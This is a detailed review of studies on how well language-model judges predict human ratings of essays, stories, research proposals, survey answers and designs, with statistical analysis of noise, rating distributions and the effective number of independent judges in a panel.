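A fair comparison of the prompts uses Opus for both, because the 0.76 comes from two models and the 0.82 from Opus alone. With the first prompt, Opus did worse than the two-model average, so the gap was wider than 0.06, but the blogger's best analysis of it gave p = 0.1. If the prompts were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in ten.

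Even if the gap is real, other differences between the prompts may have caused it. Only the audience prompt asked Opus to reason before scoring. It also had different anchors, with 10 for a likely winner and 0 for an essay near the bottom. These match a contest ranking more directly than "typical" and "rare" do. Asking for both kinds of score, each with and without written reasons, would separate the effects of audience and reasoning.

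The sample was also small. With 57 essays, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.62 to 0.85 for a correlation of 0.76, and about 0.71 to 0.89 for 0.82. These intervals assume that the readers' ranking is exact, which it isn't. The blogger knew which essays were finalists but not their order, so each could have any rank from 1 to 5. The honourable mentions shared ranks 6 and 7, and the 20 essays from outside the top 50 shared ranks 38 to 57. The blogger used maximum likelihood to find the correlation that best fits these ranges. That method assumes a distribution for the underlying scores, and the models' ordering of the bottom 20 can't be checked against the data.

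The models might also have seen the contest results. Astral Codex Ten's *Non-Book Review Contest 2025 Winners* (2025) lists the finalists and honourable mentions by title, and readers left 712 comments on one of the winning reviews. The blogger thinks this is unlikely because web scrapers couldn't reach the essays and Opus never mentioned the results in its written assessments. A model that had memorised the list would also probably not have ranked the clinical trials essay, a finalist, 19th. Still, a model can use something it has seen without mentioning it. The blogger proposed repeating the test on the 2026 book review contest before its results came out, which would show whether the models can predict results they haven't seen.

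Other choices may have made the result look slightly better. The blogger settled on scored pairs after trying forced choices, and added Opus and then the average after seeing how Haiku had done. Partway through, the blogger discovered that software had cut off some essays and joined others together, including every essay on which the models and readers had disagreed most. The blogger reran the damaged essays, except for two that were found later and dropped. Correcting the files was reasonable, and any that remain damaged would probably lower the correlation. But the blogger found the bug by asking Opus to justify one low score, and would have been less likely to notice an error that improved the fit.

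### How many readers the prediction is worth

An average of 32 readers rated each essay, according to a figure the blogger had seen quoted. Correcting for the noise in an average of 32 ratings raised the correlation from 0.76 to 0.80 for the own-judgement prompt and from 0.82 to 0.86 for the audience prompt. The blogger also estimated that the audience prompt was as accurate as the average rating of about eight randomly chosen readers.

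The correction depends on how much readers agree. The blogger cites a reliability of 0.5 from studies of similar tasks such as grant review, but the published figures fit an inter-rater correlation of about 0.25. If the inter-rater correlation were 0.5, the reliability formula would give the average of 32 readers a reliability of 0.97. The corrected correlations would then be only 0.77 and 0.83, and the audience prompt would be about as accurate as the average of two readers.

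| Correlation between two readers | Own judgement, corrected | Readers it is worth | Audience prompt, corrected | Readers it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.82 | 12 | 0.89 | 22 |
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 5 | 0.86 | 8 |
| 0.50 | 0.77 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 2.3 |

The numbers would be consistent if 0.5 were the correlation between a single reader's score and the long-run crowd rating. The correlation between two readers would then be 0.5 squared, or 0.25. Whatever the blogger intended, 0.25 is the more plausible value for agreement between two readers. In the studies that Spangher and colleagues collected, agreement between lay readers of literary excerpts was about 0.25 at most, though contest essays vary more in quality than published excerpts.

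The corrected correlation changes little across the table, but the number of readers changes almost tenfold. The estimate of about eight readers is therefore much less certain than the correlation of 0.86. The individual ratings would show how much readers agreed, and the blogger planned to ask Astral Codex Ten for them.

### A wrong idea of the audience

Opus appears to have made an error when predicting readers' votes that it didn't make when giving its own judgement. The blogger had another Claude model, Sonnet, rate how stereotypically masculine or feminine each essay was. Opus's predictions of the votes correlated with masculinity at about 0.35, but the readers' actual ranking didn't correlate with it, and Opus's own judgements showed no detectable correlation either. The predictions seem to have been based on an assumption that readers of a rationalist blog would prefer masculine essays.

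If the figures are right, the tilt was costly. Let r be the correlation between predictions and ratings, and t the correlation between predictions and a trait that has no bearing on the ratings. Removing the trait from the predictions raises their correlation with the ratings to

r / √(1 − t²).

With r = 0.82 and t = 0.35, this comes to 0.88. The improvement would equal the whole difference between 0.76 and 0.82.

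The finding is tentative, however, because the blogger tested many features of the essays, and some will correlate by chance. The sample was also only 57 essays, so the confidence interval for the correlation of 0.35 runs from about 0.10 to 0.56. A developer could check for the same kind of error by comparing the two prompts' scores on a few dozen rated items and looking for traits that affect only the predictions.

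The prompt also wrongly told Opus that readers vote for their favourites. Astral Codex Ten chose its honourable mentions by average rating, except for one added because it received an unusual number of ratings. Voting and averaging can favour different essays when opinion is divided, so an audience prompt should accurately describe how the audience gives its ratings.

### Weaker results for creativity

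Other studies of off-the-shelf judges found far less agreement with people. When Tutone and colleagues had Llama 3.3 score 100 human-written stories, its scores had a Kendall correlation with people's ratings of only 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for how surprising the story was. A Kendall correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.23 means agreement on about 62% of pairs, ignoring ties.

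Tutone and colleagues conclude that language models are unreliable judges of creativity, but their data can't support such a general claim. They tested one model, which was far from the best available in August 2026. Each story had 2.2 human ratings on average, and averages of so few ratings are noisy. The people and the model may also have read different texts. Participants could read the stories in English or Italian, 91% were native Italian speakers, and the Italian versions of the human-written stories were machine translations.

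They also report that the judge favoured AI-written stories. This is clear for originality, where the judge gave AI stories 5.00 and human stories 4.68, while people scored the two almost equally. It is less clear for overall creativity, where the judge preferred the AI stories by 0.10 points and people preferred them by 0.11. Only the judge's preference was statistically significant, because its scores hardly varied.

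Modarres and colleagues compared seven AI judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with five human raters for each of 200 Persian texts. The judges and the people answered the same questionnaire. On texts written by people, the average rank correlation between their scores was 0.34 for creativity, 0.20 for emotion and 0.07 for attractiveness. On texts written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, the correlation for creativity was only 0.20. Showing the judges examples of human scores didn't help.

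Many of these texts were single sentences, such as a line comparing a beloved's memory to a flag of peace. A sentence gives a judge much less information than a long essay, and a 3-point scale forces many ties. The low figure for attractiveness is still striking because that question is the closest to whether people will like something.

### Lay readers and experts

How well a model's own judgement predicts ratings also depends on whose opinion it resembles. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) collected five-sentence stories from 60 people and 60 language models. Each story had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", without following the obvious plot. Two graduate students with creative-writing experience acted as experts and rated all 431 valid stories. Lay raters scored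 273 of them, with five raters per story, and Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 scored them all.

The lay raters and the models both rated the AI stories as more creative than the human ones, but the experts did not. Lay and model ratings rose with linguistic complexity, including word count, whereas the experts' ratings followed the complexity of the ideas. On this task, a model's own judgement would have predicted lay opinion fairly well and expert opinion poorly.

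The models' ratings of qualities such as creativity and surprise agreed closely, with reliability coefficients of 0.86 to 0.94. The ratings could still be inaccurate, because the models may all give higher scores to longer and more elaborate stories.

Two graduate students are a small sample of expert opinion, and their preference may have another explanation. The raters also had to guess whether a person or an AI had written each story, and the experts guessed much more accurately than the lay raters. The experts may have marked stories down because they suspected an AI had written them.

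In the experiment, the models gave only their own ratings. Asking them to predict how trained writers would rate each story might have led them to give less weight to length. But it might also have produced a caricature of expert taste, like the masculine tilt in the essay contest.

### Choosing between research proposals

TASTE tested models against experts' taste in research rather than prose. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and ten AI safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

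Baig and colleagues needed this procedure because the researchers' first opinions were nearly useless as labels. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when counting only preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after discussion. Misreading accounted for 17% of the disagreements, different expectations about whether a method would work for 23%, and different weights on importance, tractability and novelty for 21%.

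The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, each labelled with one researcher's preference. It includes a pair only if that researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. This estimate often compares scores from two different people, who may use the scale differently. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

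The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%, and only Fable 5, at 60%, was narrowly above the range that guessing might produce. But the best of 19 independent guessers would be expected to score nearly 60%, because the standard error of a guesser's score on 92 pairs is about 5 points. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning setting to 60% at the highest, which is some evidence that it did more than guess.

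Baig and colleagues note that Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this task, even though both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

The models struggled partly because they did not always apply the researchers' standard. Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in answer to a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. The researchers' instructions, which the models also saw, said not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models often judged by this anyway when both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall 60%, it was right on only about 23% of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18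 pairs by 17 points.

A description of the standard helped some models. Fable 5 scored 46% without the researchers' scoring guide and 60% with it. Examples of past preferences helped GPT-5.6 Sol but made Opus 5 worse. The models' explanations suggest that they often just checked which techniques a particular researcher had liked before.

Models have also done badly at predicting how a research audience will behave. *TastyBench* gave models pairs of paper summaries and asked which paper would collect citations faster. Models close to the best then available did poorly, though its team suspects that citation speed is a flawed measure of research taste.

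### Why the essay result is so much higher

The studies use different measures, but it is possible to put them on one scale. If two sets of scores are roughly normally distributed and correlate at r, they put a random pair of items in the same order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

A correlation of 0.76 corresponds to about 77% of pairs. The table applies this formula to the rank correlations too, which makes little difference.

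| Study | Items | Raters | Ratings behind each score or label | Approximate accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| philosophybear, audience prompt | Contest essays | Blog readers | About 32 | 81% |
| philosophybear, own judgement | Contest essays | Blog readers | About 32 | 77% |
| Tutone and colleagues, creativity | Stories by people | Mostly Italian volunteers | About 2 | 62% |
| Modarres and colleagues, creativity | Short Persian texts by people | Annotators | 5 | 61% |
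| Baig and colleagues, best model | AI safety proposals | Safety researchers | 1 | 60% |

Much of the gap between the essays and the stories could come from the number of raters. If two readers' scores for an essay correlate at 0.25, the models' own judgements would have matched about 67% of pairs with two raters per essay and 63% with one, instead of 77%. Tutone and colleagues' 62% for the stories is then not far below what the models might have scored on the essays with so few raters.

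The Persian texts had five raters each, so noise explains less of their low figure. The short texts and older judge models are more likely causes. In LitBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the more upvoted of two full-length Reddit stories 73% of the time, which is much closer to the essay result.

On research proposals, the best model did worse than a typical researcher. Other researchers matched the same single-person labels 77% of the time, so having only one rater per label can't explain the model's result. On the essays, even the own-judgement scores were worth about five readers, assuming the same inter-rater correlation of 0.25. The essays ranged from finalists to entries outside the top 50, while the proposals all came from one model and had passed several rounds of selection, which left fewer obvious differences between them. Unlike predicting which essay readers will enjoy, choosing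 between proposals also depends partly on forecasting whether an experiment will work, and the researchers often disagreed about that.

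## Predicting how raters will disagree

The models in the essay contest gave each essay a single score, which is enough to rank them. But a story can get a middling average either because readers are divided or because they all find it passable, and a magazine editor might well publish a story that divides subscribers and reject one that they all find passable.

*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) gives the example of an April Fools' Day tweet about Donald Trump and fake news. Six people rated it on a scale of 0 (not offensive), 1 (maybe) and 2 (offensive). Three chose 0 and three chose 2, so the average was 1, which none of them had chosen.

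A middling score can also result from a model's tendency to score near the middle of the scale. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), a judge model called Jev put 59% of the texts it rated for humour in the middle fifth of the scale, where only 20% of the human averages fell.

Predicting the share of raters who will give each score would distinguish these cases. The editor can calculate the average from those shares, or any other summary of the scores, such as the proportion of subscribers who will give a story at least 4 out of 5.

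### Emulation and estimation

A language model can predict the spread of ratings in two ways, which *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) calls emulation and estimation. In emulation, the model rates the work many times, each time as a different rater, and the developer tallies the ratings. For example, the model might rate a story as a retired teacher, then as a student who reads only thrillers. In estimation, the developer asks the model what percentage of the group will give each score.

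Estimation needs one query per story, while emulation needs perhaps a hundred, but emulation in principle preserves which ratings come from the same person. Suppose half of the readers give story A a 7 and half give it a 4, while half give story B a 6 and half give it a 3. If the same readers like both stories, everyone prefers A, by 7 to 6 or by 4 to 3. If the stories appeal to opposite halves, the vote is tied, with one half preferring A by 7 to 3 and the other preferring B by 6 to 4. Separate estimates for A and B would be the same in both cases, but simulated raters who scored both stories could reveal the difference.

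### Distance between two spreads

The usual measure of error is total variation distance. For each score, take the gap between the actual and predicted shares of raters, ignoring its sign, then add up the gaps and halve the total:

TV = ½ Σ |actual share − predicted share|.

The result is 0 when the spreads are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. It equals the smallest share of raters who would have to change their answers for the two spreads to match. Here is an example for a divisive story on a five-point scale.

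| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual share of readers | 30% | 15% | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Predicted share | 5% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Gap | 25 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 25 |

The gaps add up to 100 percentage points, so the distance is 0.50. Both spreads average exactly 3, so the prediction would look perfect if only the averages were compared. A uniform guess, with 20% of readers at each score, would have an error of only 0.20. A raw error therefore means little unless it is compared with the error of a uniform guess on the same items.

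Total variation distance ignores the order of the scores. If every reader gives a 5, predicting that they will all give a 4 produces the same error as predicting that they will all give a 1. Wasserstein distance accounts for order by measuring how far, on average, the predicted scores would have to move along the scale to match the actual ones. It is 1 for the first prediction and 4 for the second.

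### Base models and post-trained models

Grief-Albert and colleagues tested both methods on 59 survey questions about economics, each with four possible answers. The real answers came from the Pew Research Center's panel of Americans. The researchers compared three base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions trained further to follow instructions and act as assistants. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and two sizes of Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. Each model predicted the answers of the public as a whole and of six groups, such as Republicans, Protestants and people with high incomes.

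For emulation, each model produced 100 free-text answers per question. The base models continued an interview in which the participant had already said, for example, "I am a Democrat." The post-trained models were told to answer as such a person. Another language model then matched each answer to one of the four options. For estimation, the models completed or wrote out a list of percentages. The table shows the average total variation distance. A uniform guess scored 0.271 on this measure.

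| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | – | 0.142 |

Base models were better at emulation in all three pairs, and post-trained models were better at estimation in two. Claude Opus 4.6, the only leading commercial model in the test, had about half the error of a uniform guess.

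The base models were only modestly successful at emulation, however. They beat a uniform guess in only 11 of 21 comparisons on total variation distance but in 20 of 21 on Wasserstein distance, so their misses were usually close to the right answer. Some of the error is due to chance, because only about 80 of each base model's 100 replies were usable, and a random sample of 80 real people would differ from the population by about 0.07. Even so, a developer who needed only the percentages would have done best to ask a large post-trained model for them.

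The post-trained models emulated respondents badly because they gave nearly the same answer each time. By one measure of shared word pairs, their replies were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' replies, even though the researchers had increased the randomness of the output. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training confines a model to a single character, the helpful assistant, who then plays each respondent. Post-training may also just make a model's output less varied, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

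The models also distorted the differences between groups. The researchers compared the distance between the real answers of each pair of groups, such as Democrats and Protestants, with the distance between the models' emulated answers. Base models typically shrank these distances to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. Base models were also somewhat better at showing which groups were close together and which were far apart.

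These are opinions on economics, not taste. Party loyalty shapes such opinions but is probably less useful for predicting who will enjoy a ghost story. Pew also released the data in 2020, so the models may have learned some of the results in training, which would help estimation in particular. The companies behind the leading models don't release base versions, so outsiders can't test whether the same trade-off holds for those models.

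### Which books people would read

Book preferences are closer to taste. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, showed 346 people summaries of books that The New York Times had ranked among the best of the past two decades. Each person rated from 1 to 4 how likely they were to read each of 26 books, out of 235. Language models then predicted the spread of answers among Democrats, Republicans, men and women. The models either stated percentages or wrote out 30 answers, a quick form of emulation. The table gives the total variation distance for the three strongest models.

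| Model and method | No group named | Group named | Group named, with its answers on five similar books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, percentages | 0.210 | 0.285 | 0.207 |
| GPT-4, percentages | 0.230 | 0.248 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B, percentages | 0.237 | 0.257 | 0.208 |
| Claude 3 Opus, 30 answers | 0.316 | 0.483 | 0.334 |
| GPT-4, 30 answers | 0.220 | 0.264 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3 70B, 30 answers | 0.257 | 0.359 | 0.305 |

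Naming the group made all these predictions worse. It had greatly improved predictions on political questions, so the models seem to have learned how Democrats vote but not what they read. When told to answer as Democrats, five models estimated on average that 13% would be "very unlikely" to read a book and 25% "very likely". The real figures were 33% and 12%. This resembles the mistake in the essay contest, where Opus's predictions seem to have rested on the assumption that rationalist readers would favour masculine essays. People who guessed the groups' answers made the same error about Democrats, but a smaller one.

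Giving the models real answers about similar books removed most of the stereotype. Their best estimates then had an error of about 0.21, compared with 0.24 for people given the same help. Even a perfect estimate of a group's true spread would typically have an error of about 0.15, because only about 18 people from each group rated each book. It is less clear how far the models beat guessing, because Meister and colleagues' figure of 0.363 for a uniform guess pools the books with two sets of political and cultural questions.

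The models reproduced part of the spread, but group labels led them to overestimate average enthusiasm for reading. The benchmark did not test whether the models ranked the books correctly.

It also showed that GPT-4's next-word probabilities are a poor estimate of how raters will disagree. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so the probabilities of "1", "2", "3" and "4" can be read as the shares of raters who would give each rating. On the books, this method gave errors of at least 0.65, because GPT-4 put nearly all the probability on one or two answers. Its probabilities were also wrong when the researchers told it exactly how biased a coin was and asked it to simulate a flip, even though it could state the right odds.

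### Simulated panels that predict the average

Some developers simulate a varied panel only to get a better average. *Social Agents* (Bhattacharyya, Borah and colleagues, 2026) used ten personas, one man and one woman from each of five age groups, each with a line about their tastes, such as memes and gaming culture for the young man. Each persona explained its reaction to an advert, video or webpage before scoring it, and the researchers averaged the ten scores. For most tasks, including all those described here, the prompts also contained five similar items with their real results.

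The largest gain was in predicting how much people liked the look of 398 webpages. A single GPT-4o call without a persona correlated with the average human rating at 0.28, and using the ten personas raised the correlation to 0.74. The correlations for two other large models rose from 0.35 to 0.61 and from 0.38 to 0.59.

Not all of this came from the personas, since averaging ten answers reduces random error even when the prompts are identical. For a small Llama model, the correlation was 0.02 with one plain call, 0.37 with the average of ten plain calls and 0.38 with ten personas. For a small Qwen model, the figures were 0.54, 0.54 and 0.58. Personas seem to have added more for GPT-4o, whose errors were more widely scattered with ten plain calls than with ten personas.

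Results for the other material were weaker. When the models ranked video adverts by how well people would remember them, personas raised GPT-4o's rank correlation from 0.33 to 0.41 but did not improve Qwen3 32B's. For one set of adverts, the researchers asked the models to estimate each campaign's click rate as a percentile. Personas cut GPT-4o's average percentage error from 72% to 48%. They also lowered the error of the two other models, but those models placed fewer campaigns in the correct tenth of the range.

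*Social Agents* therefore recovered the average and the ranking for webpages, and part of the ranking for videos. Bhattacharyya and colleagues did not test whether the personas disagreed about the same pages as people did. A panel like theirs would probably understate disagreement by missing the variation within each group. The variance of all ratings is the average variance within groups plus the variance of the groups' averages. Suppose the groups' averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1.5. The total variance is then 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. Personas that each predicted their own group's average perfectly would reproduce only the 0.25, a tenth of the total variance.

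The personas also matched some groups' ratings far better than others'. GPT-4o's young male persona correlated at 0.71 with the average ratings of men aged 18 to 24, but its personas for people over 55 correlated at only 0.22 to 0.25. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suspect this gap arose because older people wrote less of the training text. If fewer older people rated the pages, noisier averages could also explain part of it. The 0.71 correlation does not show that the model captured anything distinctive about young men, because a persona that tracked general appeal would correlate with the ratings of most groups.

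### Design choices

*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared the spread and ranking of simulated choices with those of real ones. The real choices came from 29 studies in which 2,073 people picked their favourite among alternative designs, mostly for apps and websites. GPT-4.1 received the same images and simulated the participants in two ways. In one, a prompt described the whole audience and the model wrote answers for 20 participants at a time. In the other, it simulated one participant per conversation.

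The simulated audience slightly overstated how much people disagreed, while simulating participants one at a time greatly understated it. The researchers measured how evenly choices were divided on a scale from 0, where everyone picks the same design, to 1, where all designs are picked equally often. Real participants averaged 0.86, the simulated audience 0.93 and the participants simulated one at a time 0.28. For a choice between two designs, these values correspond to splits of about 72 to 28, 65 to 35 and 95 to 5.

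The simulated audience's spread differed significantly from the real one in 44% of the 78 tasks, compared with 91% for individual personas. The simulated and real audiences had the same favourite design in 53% of tasks. With GPT-5.2 this rose to 65%, though 78 tasks are too few to establish the improvement. Removing all details about the participants made almost no difference, which suggests the model gained little from knowing who they were.

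GPT-5.2 found the favourite design 65% of the time. Guessing would find it at most half the time, and less often in tasks with more than two designs. Kuric and colleagues' conclusion that language models fail to predict design preferences is therefore too strong as a claim about ranking. The simulated audience partly reproduced the ranking and the spread, but neither well enough to replace a test with users. All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, a company that runs such tests, and their data are private.

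### Models that disagree about the same audience

A model often states the same spread of opinion when asked again, which can make that spread look trustworthy. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) asked nine open-weight models for the probability that a described traveller would choose each of 300 American airports, and ran similar tests with 300 restaurants and 300 household products. Each model usually settled on a stable set of favourites within a few repetitions.

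The likeliest destination often differed between models. Two large versions of Meta's Llama, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, gave the same one for only 6 of 20 travellers. The 70-billion version and a small Llama gave the same one for only 1 of the 20. Switching between the small model and either large one changed the spread more than any change to the prompt did, including changes to the traveller's age or education.

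Huang and colleagues had no human choices to compare with the models' answers, so their test can't show whether any model recovered the spread, the average or the ranking. It does show that most of the models must be wrong about the same travellers, however consistent their answers are.

### Learning the spread from real ratings

Past ratings can correct the spread, just as answers about similar books did. In *CrowdLLM*, Lin, Tian and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 3 12B produce typical ratings for a product. A small second model, trained on real users' ratings, then added a personal deviation for each simulated user. They tested this on Amazon products left out of the training data, each with at least 20 ratings.

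For beauty products, the average error in a product's mean rating was 0.87 points when Gemma simulated users from personas and 0.21 with the added model. The rescaled Wasserstein distance fell from 0.09 to 0.04. For musical instruments, the error in the mean fell from 0.47 to 0.22 and the distance from 0.14 to 0.05. A similar small model without Gemma did almost as well on the spread, but its averages were about as wrong as those from the personas. The combination predicted both better than either part alone. The method also used the text of users' reviews in training, so it may do less well where only scores exist.

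Predicting which items will divide people is harder. Zhang and Çöltekin trained small models on comments that people had rated for offensiveness, hate or toxicity. Some models predicted the variance of the ratings directly, and others predicted the full distribution of ratings. Both approaches produced predictions that correlated with the variance of the human ratings at roughly 0.3 to 0.45. Noise in the human data lowers these correlations somewhat. Most of the comments rated for toxicity had only five ratings, and a variance calculated from five ratings has a standard error of about 70% of the true variance if the ratings are roughly normal.

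Two hostile camps and a broad range of mild opinions can have similar variances, so Zhang and Çöltekin also measured opposition directly:

opposition = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid),

where the three shares are those of raters at the low end, the high end and the middle of the scale. It reaches 1 when half the raters are at each end. If 1 and 2 count as low and 4 and 5 as high, the readers of the divisive story in the earlier table score 0.81 and the prediction scores 0.25. The trained models made the same kind of error. For comments with real opposition close to 1, they predicted about 0.4.

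However, even a good predictor should fall somewhat short on such comments. If 70% of a population finds a comment offensive and 30% does not, four random raters will split evenly 26% of the time. Many evenly split comments would therefore look less divisive with more raters. Collecting dozens of ratings for each of a few hundred such comments would show how much of the gap between 0.4 and 1 comes from model error.

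## Averaging several model judges

A simulated panel draws many answers from one model. A developer can also average the scores of several different judge models. In the essay contest, the average of two Claude models' scores matched readers' ratings much better than either model's scores alone. Averaging helps less the more often the judges make the same mistakes.

### How errors cancel

Suppose a story's crowd rating is 6. If one judge gives it a 7 and another a 5, their errors cancel and the average is 6. If both give it a 7, the average is still 7, so adding the second judge doesn't reduce the error.

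Over many stories, each judge's error has a part that all the judges share and a part peculiar to that judge. Averaging n judges leaves the shared part untouched and divides the variance of the peculiar part by n. If every judge's errors have variance σ² and any two judges' errors correlate at c, the average has an error variance of

σ²(c + (1 − c)/n).

A panel of m independent judges would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

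m = n / (1 + (n − 1)c).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) takes this formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. Five judges with c = 0.6 are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent judges. If each judge's typical error is 1 point, averaging the five reduces it to 0.82, compared with 0.45 for five independent judges. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/c, which is 1.67 here, so even a thousand such judges would leave a typical error of 0.77.

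The formula assumes equally accurate judges. With c = 0.6, averaging two judges beats using the better one alone only if the worse judge's typical error is less than about 23% larger. The judges' scores should also have a similar spread, because a judge that uses the whole scale has more influence on the average than one that gives almost everything a 7.

### Averaging without a true answer

Subjective work has no true answer, so a judge's error is the gap between its score and a stated target, such as the long-run crowd rating. The value of c therefore depends on which audience the judges are predicting. For example, judges that all reward elaborate sentences share an error when predicting readers who don't care about such sentences, but not when predicting readers who reward them equally.

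High agreement between judges doesn't prove that they share errors, because accurate judges will agree anyway. If each judge's scores correlate at r with the long-run crowd rating and at q with another judge's scores, their errors correlate at

c = (q − r²) / (1 − r²).

With r = 0.8, two judges whose scores correlate at 0.64 have independent errors. If their scores correlate at 0.86, c is about 0.6.

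The effective number also shows how many readers a panel is worth. At an inter-rater correlation of 0.25, one judge with r = 0.8 is worth about five readers. Five such judges with c = 0.6 are worth about eight, and a panel of any size is worth no more than nine.

Noisy human ratings make c look too high, because the same noise enters every judge's measured error. If the judges' errors are independent but a developer measures them against the average of only ten of these readers, the errors will appear to correlate at about 0.29, and five judges will appear equivalent to 2.3 independent ones.

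Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared the answers of 32 models with the range of answers people gave, instead of treating one answer as correct. The questions were about language inference, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and many people had already answered each one. The models' shares of votes for each answer came as close to the human shares as a random sample of 2.3 to 3.8 people would, depending on the dataset. The researchers estimated that an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only 2.4 to 4.0 people.

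### Predicting one person's taste

*The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste* (Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2018) models when other people's opinions improve a prediction of how much one person will enjoy something. In the model, the improvement depends on taste discrimination (roughly, how sharply judgements separate one item from another), the crowd's diversity, and the crowd's similarity to that person.

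Simple arithmetic shows why similarity and diversity pull against each other. If the person's ratings correlate at s with each adviser's, and the advisers' ratings correlate at d with one another, the average of n advisers correlates with the person's ratings at

s × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)d)).

Suppose each adviser's ratings have a correlation of 0.25 with the target person's ratings (s) and 0.25 with every other adviser's (d). One adviser then gives a correlation of 0.25 with the target, the average of twelve gives 0.45, and the average of an unlimited number gives 0.50. Choosing advisers more similar to the target might raise s to 0.4, but people who resemble the same person also tend to resemble one another. If d rises to 0.5 as a result, twelve advisers reach 0.54. If d stayed at 0.25, they would reach 0.72.

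IESE Insight's *Taste Test* describes two laboratory studies. In one, 108 people rated how much they liked pieces of music from many genres. In the other, people watched clips from short films and forecast how much they would enjoy the full films, then watched and rated them a week later. In both studies, simple averages of other participants' judgements helped predict an individual's enjoyment. About 10 to 15 opinions could be enough if the crowd had a good balance of similarity and diversity. Almost any outside opinion helped with unfamiliar items, but for familiar ones it was better to ask people with similar tastes.

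These advisers were human, but the same arithmetic applies to model judges. A panel that has little resemblance to a particular reader will predict that reader's ratings poorly, however many models it contains.

### Repeated samples from one model

The simplest panel is one model asked the same question several times. People can do something similar by guessing twice and averaging, which is called the inner crowd. In Astral Codex Ten's *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)*, nearly 7,000 survey respondents twice guessed a distance that was actually 2,486 km. The typical first guess was off by 918 km. Averaging it with a stranger's guess reduced the error by about 200 km, while averaging it with the same person's second guess reduced the error by 2 to 13 km, depending on how the blog treated wild guesses. One way of averaging a person's own two guesses slightly increased the error.

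The same post describes a larger study by van Dolder and van den Assem, who analysed guesses from a Dutch casino's contest to estimate the number of objects in a container. The average of unlimited guesses from one person would be about as accurate as the average of one guess each from two people. The formula above gives this result if one person's errors correlate at 0.5 and different people's errors are independent.

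*Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026) compared sampling one model repeatedly with using different models. GPT-4o mini, a large Qwen model and a small Llama model estimated people's weights, objects' weights and product prices from 100 photographs per task. For the two weight tasks, the researchers also sampled each model 15 times at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is.

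Taking the median of the three models' answers worked best overall, beating 68% of individual guesses on average. Adding samples at different temperatures did not significantly improve the result. In one example, Llama overestimated a person's weight and the other two models underestimated it, so combining their answers cancelled some of the error, while repeating Llama's guess would have kept the overestimate.

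The 68% is weaker evidence for combining models than it seems, because the median of three guesses can never be the furthest from the truth. A better reason to combine them is that no single model was the most accurate on every task, so a user who takes the median doesn't need to know which model to trust. However, the models were estimating weights and prices, which have true values, and Talebirad and colleagues leave subjective judgements to future work.

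Repetition can still remove random noise where there is a lot of it, as it did for the small Llama model that rated webpages.

### Panels of different models

Different models share fewer errors than repeated samples from one model do, but they still share many. Kohli gave nine models from seven families language-inference questions and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The effective number of independent models was only 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5% of the questions, and when they all gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. The best single model roughly tied with the panel on one dataset and beat it on two others. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature barely changed the effective number, and having the models reason first lowered it to 1.9.

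Part of the shortfall comes from scoring judges against the majority's answer, which counts a judge as wrong even when nearly half of people agree with it. Kohli simulated panels of ten independent people and found that the effective number of independent votes was only 4.0 to 5.8. That range is a fairer standard for nine models than nine independent votes.

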